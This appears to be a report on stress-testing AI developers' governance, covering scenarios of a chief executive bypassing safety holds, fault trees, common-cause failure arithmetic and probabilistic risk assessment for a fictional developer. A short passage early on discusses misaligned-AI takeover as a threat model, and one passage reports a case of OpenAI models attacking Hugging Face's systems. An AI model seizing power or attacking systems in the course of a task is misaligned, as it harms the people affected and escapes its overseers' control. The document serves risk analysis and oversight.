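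Forethought recommends rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and sharing access to powerful systems among several independent parties. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but not all of them alone. Government oversight, for example, would remain. Without accepting the rest of the argument, a scenario writer can go through the company's safeguards and mark each one that the chief executive could switch off without anyone's consent.

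According to the paper, all three dangers depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, and two also depend on governments and armies using such AI. AI's cyber capability has advanced quickly since then, as OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows, but a model that can break into networks still can't replace a workforce.

Some critics also think that a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's, would be much worse than a takeover by a person. In their view, a measure against coups could do more harm than good if it made an AI takeover more likely. Sharing powerful systems more widely might have this effect, since more organizations could then lose control of them. One reply is that the two dangers rise together, because anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it so much that it could easily seize power for itself. Developers can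 write scenarios without settling this, but a company with time for only one scenario about its leaders should probably choose concealment or corrupted information, neither of which requires any advance in AI.

### How the text gets softened

At most companies, the person who approves the finished scenario will also appear in it. A chief executive may have to sign off on a document in which the chief executive lies to the board. Small edits can also remove the scenario's point without anyone intending to suppress it. A lawyer might cut a sentence that assigns blame, a manager might ask for a more neutral word, and the author might accept both changes to get the document approved before the holidays. The invented examples below show the effect of such edits.

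| First draft | After review | What a reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive overrules the head of testing and releases the model. | A miscommunication leads to an early release. | Somebody objected, and somebody with more authority refused |
| The chief executive tells the board that testing is complete, knowing that it isn't. | A stakeholder gives the board incomplete information. | Whose word the board can't rely on |
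| The largest investor threatens to withhold $5 billion unless the company lifts the hold. | Commercial considerations inform the timeline. | There was a threat, and who made it |
| The chief executive gives two people sole access to the strongest model. | Access arrangements evolve. | Who can grant access alone |

The softer versions lead to different fixes, though objecting to them can seem petty because they aren't exactly false. Workshop participants who read about a miscommunication will estimate how often messages get lost and recommend a clearer form for hold notices. If they read that the chief executive overruled the head of testing, they have to ask whether one person should be able to do that.

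Reviewers can improve a scenario by correcting facts and removing speculation about character, as long as the text still specifies who acted, what power they used and what they knew. If the draft has the chief executive releasing the model "out of greed", for example, a reviewer should cut the phrase, because the safeguards have to work whatever the motive. To check that the edits haven't removed essential details, the author can give the final version to a colleague who hasn't seen the draft and ask which decision right the leader misused. If the colleague can't tell, the author should restore the earlier wording.

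### Four remedies

*A fixed list of required breakdowns* does the most good, because it applies before anyone starts writing. If every set of scenarios must include concealment, coercion, a hidden aim and corrupted information, no employee has to suggest that the chief executive might lie. The auditors' presumption removes the same awkwardness. Scenario writers may still satisfy the list with something harmless, such as a leader who hides a minor delay and confesses the next day. The list should therefore require that the leader misuses a real decision right and that at least one safeguard fails as a result. Someone other than the chief executive, preferably a committee of independent directors, should control the list.

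Using *roles instead of names* has almost no downside. "The chief executive" is easier to discuss than a particular person, and the scenario stays usable after that person leaves. Everyone will still know who holds the job, though, and roles can hide that one person has several of them. In 2023, for example, Altman sat on the board that was supposed to oversee him. A scenario that uses roles should list who holds more than one and who appoints whom.

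*Anonymous contributions* let a tester describe how her own manager could get around a hold. ISA 240, an auditing standard, notes that tips and complaints often bring frauds to light. But anonymity is weak in a small group. If only four people know how the company approves access to its strongest model, a contribution that describes the process must have come from one of them. An outside facilitator can help by combining several contributions and removing details that the scenario doesn't need.

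*Outside authors* don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, but they know less about how the company works. An executive who hires them can choose agreeable ones or restrict whom they interview, so it would be better for the independent directors to hire them and receive the first draft at the same time as management. The author could also have the right to resign and explain why to the directors. Auditors can similarly consider withdrawing from an audit in exceptional cases of fraud, and they must then find out whether they have a duty to report their reasons to a regulator.

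These four remedies work best together, but even then they fail if the chief executive has the final say over the text. Leaders should be able to comment on a scenario they appear in, and the independent directors should approve it. If the chief executive effectively chooses those directors, someone outside the company should also read the unedited version.

### What if a court sees it?

Company lawyers reasonably worry that, after an accident, a plaintiff could obtain the scenario and tell a jury that the company had predicted its own chief executive would mislead the board. Writing carefully or deleting messages may not prevent this. Ilya Sutskever used self-deleting email, but a lawyer still questioned him under oath about his memo.

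One response is to have lawyers direct the exercise, so that legal privilege might keep some of it confidential. The protection varies between legal systems and can be uncertain. Lawyers may also restrict the scenario to a handful of people, which can defeat the purpose if the engineers who could fix the problem never read it.

A fixed list also offers some legal protection. If the company writes the same four scenarios every year, whoever is in charge, a plaintiff will find it harder to present one of them as a warning about a particular person. Each scenario should state that it is hypothetical and record what the company did in response. The main danger to the company is a document that recommends a fix and has no reply. Such a document may embarrass the company in court, but that risk also gives leaders a reason to answer the recommendation.

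Auditors already write down concerns about fraud that they may later have to disclose. The PCAOB expects them to document their discussion of how fraud could occur at a client, including when they held it and who took part, and notes that they may have to disclose possible fraud in response to a subpoena.

### Accusing people without evidence

An executive might object that asking staff to imagine their leader deceiving the board amounts to an accusation, when the company has found no sign of dishonesty. The objection has some merit, since leaders who feel under suspicion may share less with colleagues, and a rival executive could use a workshop to spread a rumour.

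A scenario about a compromised leader is mainly a claim about what the job allows. If the chief executive can lift a hold alone, that is true however honest the current one is, and the next one will have the same power. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and adds that "even otherwise honest individuals can commit fraud" under enough pressure. Two of the four forms of compromised leadership don't involve dishonesty, since a coerced leader is partly a victim and a misinformed one is mistaken.

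A scenario becomes an accusation if it borrows details from a real person's life, such as their debts or a known quarrel with a director, or if the company writes one about an unpopular executive and none about the others. An editor can keep out the personal details, and the fixed list prevents the company from singling out one executive.

Scenarios also need to stay separate from investigations. A vivid story can make people more confident that something happened, although it adds no evidence. An employee who has seen real misconduct can also present it as a hypothetical because that feels safer than reporting it. But the PCAOB cautions that people who allege fraud may be mistaken or have motives of their own. So if a facilitator suspects that a contribution describes a real event, she should take it out of the workshop and pass it to an independent director, who can find out whether it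 is true.

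## Working back from a catastrophe and estimating joint failure

Each scenario so far has covered a single breakdown. But a developer with several safeguards can survive most single failures, so its worst accidents will probably involve several failures together. A writer can find these combinations by starting from the accident and working back, as banks do in a reverse stress test. The writer then has to estimate how likely the safeguards are to fail together, and the most obvious calculation gives an answer that is far too low.

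### Three safeguards that all have to fail

Calder is a fictional developer. Its framework requires two safeguards for any model that can break into well-defended networks: identity checks on users, and a filter that blocks help with attacks. The outcome Calder wants to avoid is releasing such a model without them. Three things should prevent this:

- *Testing.* Calder's release software rejects any model that scores above the cyber threshold, unless both safeguards are switched on.
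- *The hold.* The head of testing can stop a launch for any good reason, including an unfinished test.
- *Board review.* A committee of directors has to approve every major release.

Any one of these can stop the release, so it goes ahead only if all three fail. Calder is better protected than the company in the earlier formula, where any danger that testing missed reached the public.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could use fault trees for this kind of reasoning. A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and its causes underneath. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. Calder's tree has an AND gate over the three safeguard failures and an OR gate over the two causes listed for each.

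| Safeguard | A cause the chief executive can produce | A cause nobody intends |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The launch moves forward, and testers drop the long exercise that would have revealed the danger | The only two people who can run the exercise have left |
| Hold | The chief executive lifts it before the exercise has run | The head of testing has resigned, and her acting replacement doesn't know that he can place one |
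| Board review | The directors get a summary that leaves out the missing exercise | The launch falls between meetings, so one busy director approves it by email |

One cause from each row is enough to produce the accident, which makes eight combinations. Engineers call each combination a minimal cut set because the accident needs every failure in it. Each set in this tree contains three separate failures, which can make the accident seem unlikely.

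### One person who defeats all three

At Calder, the chief executive has all three powers described in the middle column. He sets the test schedule, can lift a hold and controls what the board sees. If he is determined to launch, he needs no luck or accomplices. The tree therefore has a ninth cut set with only one member.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six causes independently has a 10% chance of occurring at a given launch. Each safeguard then fails 19% of the time, and all three fail at about 0.7% of launches. If there is also a 2% chance that the chief executive uses all three powers to get a model released, the total rises to about 2.7%, and his actions account for three-quarters of it.

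Touzet and colleagues suggest using cut sets to decide which routes to quantify and fix first. Calder should start with the route that needs only one person, the chief executive, and it can close that route by taking away any one of his three powers. A minimum testing period would do this but would delay the launch by days. Having the head of testing send her report straight to the directors would also do it, with almost no delay or expense. The chief executive could still try to persuade the directors, but he would have to do it openly.

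### The scenario as a dated timeline

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 5 April | Calder starts testing a new model and plans to take 20 working days. It has set aside the last ten for an exercise in which the model tries to break into a realistic copy of a company's network. The launch date is 12 May. |
| Thursday 8 April | A rival announces a launch for 27 April. |
| Friday 9 April | The chief executive moves Calder's launch to 23 April and ends testing on 16 April. The exercise no longer fits. |
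| Friday 16 April | The testers finish the short tests. The model scores just below the cyber threshold, so the release software accepts it. The test report lists the exercise as "not run". |
| Monday 19 April | The head of testing places a hold until she can run the exercise, which would take until 30 April. |
| Tuesday 20 April | The chief executive lifts the hold because no test has found a danger. |
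| Wednesday 21 April | The board committee meets. A one-page summary from the chief executive's office reads "testing complete, no threshold crossed, no open holds". The directors approve the launch. |
| Friday 23 April | Calder releases the model without the identity checks or the filter. |
| Saturday 15 May | Criminals use the model to break into a firm that runs appointment systems for 40 hospitals. |
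| Thursday 20 May | The firm discloses the attack without knowing whose model the criminals used. |
| Monday 24 May | Calder matches the attack to its own records. |

The chief executive could defend every phrase in the summary. The testers had completed the shortened schedule, no test they ran had crossed the threshold, and no hold was open because he had lifted it the day before. He may sincerely believe the model is safe. The directors would have needed to ask what the original schedule contained, and the summary gave them no reason to ask.

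The gaps between the last three dates come from a real case. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible on 20 July, according to its own presentation, which Willison (2026) uses to reconstruct events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) published a statement the next day. It therefore took OpenAI nine days to learn of its part in the attack, four of them after Hugging Face had disclosed it. One case can't establish what is typical, but a writer who has the company withdraw its model within an hour of an attack should explain how the company found out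 so quickly.

The timeline also needs checking for people who behave in ways that are convenient for the plot. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, recommends asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone is following their incentives. At Calder, the weak point is Tuesday evening, when the head of testing has just lost her hold and the committee is due to meet in the morning. The writer needs a reason why she doesn't phone a director. Perhaps she assumes that the directors will see her report, or perhaps the last person who went around the chief executive no longer works there. If Calder's staff say that she would certainly phone, the writer needs another way for the board review to fail.

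AI Futures Project also warns that readers can't tell which details of a story matter. The hospitals make this story vivid but don't affect whether the safeguards fail. The rival's announcement matters only because it shortens testing, which a contract deadline could also have done. The writer can mark the details that the outcome depends on, so that workshop participants don't spend their time debating others, such as the appointment systems.

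Detail can also distort probability estimates, because people tend to judge events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, even though each added detail makes a story less likely. The probability that all this happens with a launch on exactly 23 April is close to zero and isn't useful. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, recommends estimating probabilities for classes of scenarios instead. Workshop participants should therefore make their estimates from the fault tree before they read the timeline.

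### Why multiplying the averages goes wrong

The estimate below goes beyond the release of a dangerous model to include the company's failure to stop it before it does serious harm. The three safeguards are now testing, the hold and, in place of board review, monitoring after release, which might have caught the criminals in time to close their account. All the inputs are illustrative.

Suppose the company is in a normal state 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it is in a strained state, a period in which an organizational breakdown has weakened every safeguard. Given a dangerous model, each safeguard fails with probability 0.05 in the normal state and 0.5 in the strained state. The average failure rate of each safeguard is

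0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

An analyst who assumes that the safeguards fail independently will multiply this average by itself:

0.095³ ≈ 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,170

But the company is never in an average state. The correct method is to work out the joint failure in each state and then add the results, weighted by how often each state occurs:

0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.0126, or about 1 in 79

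The correct answer is about 15 times higher, and 99% of it comes from the strained state.

The same result follows from taking the safeguards one at a time and applying the rule that Paté-Cornell gives for two events: the probability of both is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Testing fails 9.5% of the time. Each failure is evidence that the company is in the strained state, which raises the probability that the next safeguard fails too. When testing has failed, the chance that the company is strained is 53%, and the hold fails 29% of the time instead of 9.5%. When both have failed, the chance of strain is 92%, and monitoring fails 46% of the time. Multiplying 0.095 by 0.287 and 0.463 gives 0.0126 again.

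Engineers call a condition like this a common cause. Paté-Cornell's example is an earthquake, which shakes every part of a building at once. A backup pump is no help if the same earthquake breaks both pumps.

### Which fix helps most

With the same invented inputs, a developer can compare several improvements.

| Change | Chance that all the safeguards fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26% | |
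| Halve each failure rate in the normal state | 1.25% | under 1% |
| Halve the time in the strained state | 0.64% | nearly half |
| Add a fourth safeguard with the same weaknesses | 0.63% | about half |
| Halve each failure rate in the strained state | 0.17% | 87% |
| Protect one safeguard from strain, so that it always fails at 0.05 | 0.14% | 89% |

Better tests in calm periods do almost nothing to reduce the risk here, although most safety engineers probably spend their time on them. The fourth safeguard also cuts the risk by less than the 90% or so that an analyst would expect if the safeguards failed independently, because it weakens in the same weeks as the other three.

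The most effective change is to protect one safeguard from whatever strains the rest, even if it works no better than the others under normal conditions. For example, a monitoring team might have its own budget and a manager whom the chief executive can't replace alone, or an outside evaluator might have a contract that fixes the length of the tests.

These results depend on strain being severe. If strain only doubled each failure rate, from 0.05 to 0.1, halving the normal failure rates would cut the total by 46%, while halving the time under strain would cut it by 21%. So before choosing a fix, a developer needs to estimate how badly its safeguards deteriorate under pressure. It could do this by running drills in the week of a real launch and comparing the results with drills in a quiet month.

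The 10% should be the chance that the company is under strain when a dangerous model arrives, but it is easy to misread as the share of the year the company spends under strain. The two can differ because companies tend to be under strain around launches. Five strained weeks make up about 10% of a year, but if 30% of dangerous models arrive in those weeks, the chance of joint failure is 3.8%, three times the original figure.

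The calculation also leaves out Calder's chief executive. It assumes that the three safeguards still fail independently in the strained state, each with a 50% probability. A leader who can disable testing, the hold and monitoring makes all three fail together. If the company spent 1% of its time under such a leader, 10% under ordinary strain and 89% in the normal state, the total would rise to 2.3%. The time under that leader would add almost as much risk as the time under ordinary strain, which is ten times as long.

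Since nobody knows the right inputs, a developer should vary them. This table keeps the normal failure rate at 0.05.

| Share of time under strain | Each safeguard fails at 0.3 | Each fails at 0.5 | Each fails at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.07% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.28% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 0.68% | 3.1% | 12.8% |

The highest figure in the table is almost 200 times the lowest, so the table is a poor guide to how dangerous the company is. It is more useful for deciding what the company should fix, because in every cell the strained state accounts for more than 80% of the risk, and halving the time spent in that state reduces the risk more than halving the normal failure rates does.

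### What one event in 25 company-years reveals

A developer would like to replace these guesses with recorded frequencies. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers were followed for five years, or 25 company-years, and had one severe organizational breakdown among them. The obvious estimate is 1/25, or 4% a year for each company.

If breakdowns occur at random at a steady rate, the exact 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 0.1% to 22% a year. At 0.1%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing even one event in 25 company-years. At 22%, we would expect five or six events, and there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the record. A record with no events wouldn't be very reassuring either, since it would be compatible with a rate of up to about 12% a year.

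This uncertainty also affects the joint estimate. If breakdowns occur at a rate of 4% a year and each strains the company for three months, the company is under strain 1% of the time. With the earlier failure rates, the chance that all three safeguards fail is then about 0.14%. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives a range of 0.016% to 0.7%.

Even this wide range is too optimistic. It rests on the assumptions that the five companies are alike, that the rate stays the same while they grow and their models improve, and that outsiders hear about every breakdown, which they don't. The count also depends on how the analyst defines a breakdown. It may be one if only cases in which a board dismissed a chief executive and then took him back qualify, but it could be dozens if every shortened test does.

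More data would narrow the estimate, but collecting it would take a long time. Ten events in 250 company-years would also give 4%, with an interval from about 1.9% to 7.4%, but twelve developers would need about 21 years to accumulate that much data. A company can learn faster from similar systems elsewhere and from its own near misses, such as weeks when it brought a launch date forward during testing. According to Paté-Cornell, when engineers assessed the first nuclear power plants, their best source of experience was the reactors in US Navy submarines.

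### How risk analysts brought management into the calculation

The two-state calculation is a simple version of probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each, given those before it. Engineers developed the method in detail for nuclear power plants in the 1970s. Its classical form focused on the physical system, so an analysis might include a failed valve but not the reason nobody had maintained it.

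*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) sets out a way to include those reasons. SAM stands for System-Action-Management. The analyst starts with what can break in the system, then looks at the decisions and actions that make a breakage more likely, and finally at the management factors behind those actions, such as incentives, training and hiring.

The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* illustrates this with a ship that loses power. At the system level, the ship may drift, run aground and spill oil. Engine maintenance affects whether the ship loses power, and the crew's skill affects whether they can control the drift. Management sets the time and budget for maintenance and decides whom to hire. The analyst can then calculate how much oil is likely to spill under a tighter budget.

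The calculation adds up the possible actions:

P(failure, given a policy) = sum over actions of P(failure, given the action) × P(action, given the policy)

Suppose testing at Calder misses a dangerous model 5% of the time if the testers run the long exercise and 40% of the time if they drop it. When the launch date is fixed, they drop it at 60% of launches, so testing misses a dangerous model 26% of the time. When the date can move, they drop it at only 10% of launches, and the miss rate is 8.5%. These numbers are also invented, but an analyst can use the same calculation to compare a management policy with a technical fix on the same scale.

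Murphy and Paté-Cornell also model three ways a person might form an intention (rational choice, bounded rationality and rule-following) and, separately, whether the person carries it out successfully. A manager might drop the exercise because she judges that her bonus outweighs the risk, because the shorter schedule was the first one that looked acceptable, or because a company rule allows it for minor updates. Changing her bonus would fix only the first problem. If she intended to run the exercise but the testers set it up wrongly, the testers need training.

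According to the National Academies, an analyst using SAM can treat a human or management error either as a step in the accident or as an outside event that causes several failures at once. The strained state is the second kind. The National Academies also criticize a study of oil-spill risk in Alaska for assuming that human error causes 80% of the risk. Almost any failure leads to a human decision if the analyst traces it back far enough, the share varies widely between systems, and some errors may be counted twice. An AI developer should be just as wary of any fixed figure for how much of its risk is organizational.

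Paté-Cornell and Murphy (1996), in *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis*, reviewed three uses of the method. One concerned the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, for which *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms* considered remedies ranging from backup equipment to new maintenance procedures. The other two concerned the space shuttle's heat shield and the risks of anaesthesia. Across the three, Paté-Cornell and Murphy noticed the importance of informal rewards, the difficulty of communicating uncertainty, and the short cuts people take when time and money run low.

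Paté-Cornell reports that drug and alcohol abuse by anaesthetists, which hospitals worried about most, was not a major source of risk to patients in the anaesthesia study. Ordinary distraction and lack of competence mattered more. The model estimated that periodic recertification would cut accidents by 23% to 29%, a day of simulator training a year by 16%, and better supervision of trainees by 14%. Scenario writers should remember this if they are drawn to a scheming chief executive, because Calder may face more risk from schedules that are a little too short at every launch.

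These percentages come from a model, not from measurements in operating theatres. Paté-Cornell and Murphy say they quantified the links between management and failure only coarsely, using statistics where they existed but most often expert opinion. Severe anaesthesia accidents happen in about 1 in 10,000 operations, and hospitals perform so many that analysts could check the model's overall result against a known rate, which is a great advantage over AI developers.

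### Should a developer estimate this at all?

Some researchers think that public data can't support numbers of this kind. In their systems-safety study, Carlucci and colleagues considered quantifying the loss of control over AI systems but decided against it because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of what a model is inclined to do are still too immature to provide inputs. They consider cyberattacks by human criminals more suitable because analysts already have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records.

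Others argue that developers can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate, because a company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, tell developers to "put a number on your uncertainty, even if that number is itself a guess", and to update it as they learn more. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that none included a process for estimating probabilities. They published the essay through MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, and expect honest estimates to show that development should stop. A developer could accept their advice about numbers without sharing that expectation.

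Touzet and colleagues make the more practical argument that estimates let decision-makers compare scenarios, see which step contributes most to the risk and decide where better evidence would be most useful. They acknowledge that people give too much weight to figures that look precise and that an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. They also criticize published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to neglect the dependence between events, which is the mistake in the 0.00086 figure. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, as does Jakub Kryś, one of Carlucci's co-authors, so people within the same organization disagree.

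The history of the space shuttle's heat shield supports the case for estimating. Paté-Cornell and a colleague estimated that the shield's tiles would cause the loss of about 1 mission in 1,000, and they mapped the areas where damage would be most dangerous. They also considered organizational changes, such as giving maintenance crews more time between flights. One reviewer rejected the study because it wasn't based on "data", meaning missions already lost because of the tiles. NASA made some of the changes the study considered but didn't improve the way insulation was attached to the shuttle's external tank. In 2003 a piece of that insulation came off and hit *Columbia*'s wing, and everyone on board died.

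One accident doesn't prove that the 1 in 1,000 estimate was right. The study was useful because it identified a weak point and possible remedies before there were any failures to count. But Paté-Cornell had records of debris hits from about 30 flights and knew the properties of the tiles. AI developers have no comparable measurements of how their executives behave under pressure, so Carlucci and colleagues' objection is stronger when applied to them.

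Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take a middle position. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This suits organizational failures because workshop participants can often agree that something is more likely than 1 in 100, even if they can't agree on a precise figure such as 1.3%. But in the basic formula that Touzet and colleagues quote from the paper, the probability of harm depends on whether a capability exists, whether someone misuses it and whether the misuse does damage. The formula has no separate term for the company's own decisions, so an assessor could complete it without considering who can lift a hold.

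These estimates are probably most useful for comparing fixes, since that comparison came out the same under most of the changes to the inputs. They are much less suitable for showing that a model is safe enough to release. If a company sets its limit at 1%, an executive who wants to launch can lower the estimate from 1.3% to 0.9% by assuming slightly less time under strain, and nobody can prove him wrong. Calder could honestly report the chance of joint failure as anything between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 8. That range is too wide to justify a launch, but Calder doesn't need a narrower one to decide that the head of testing should send her report straight to the directors.
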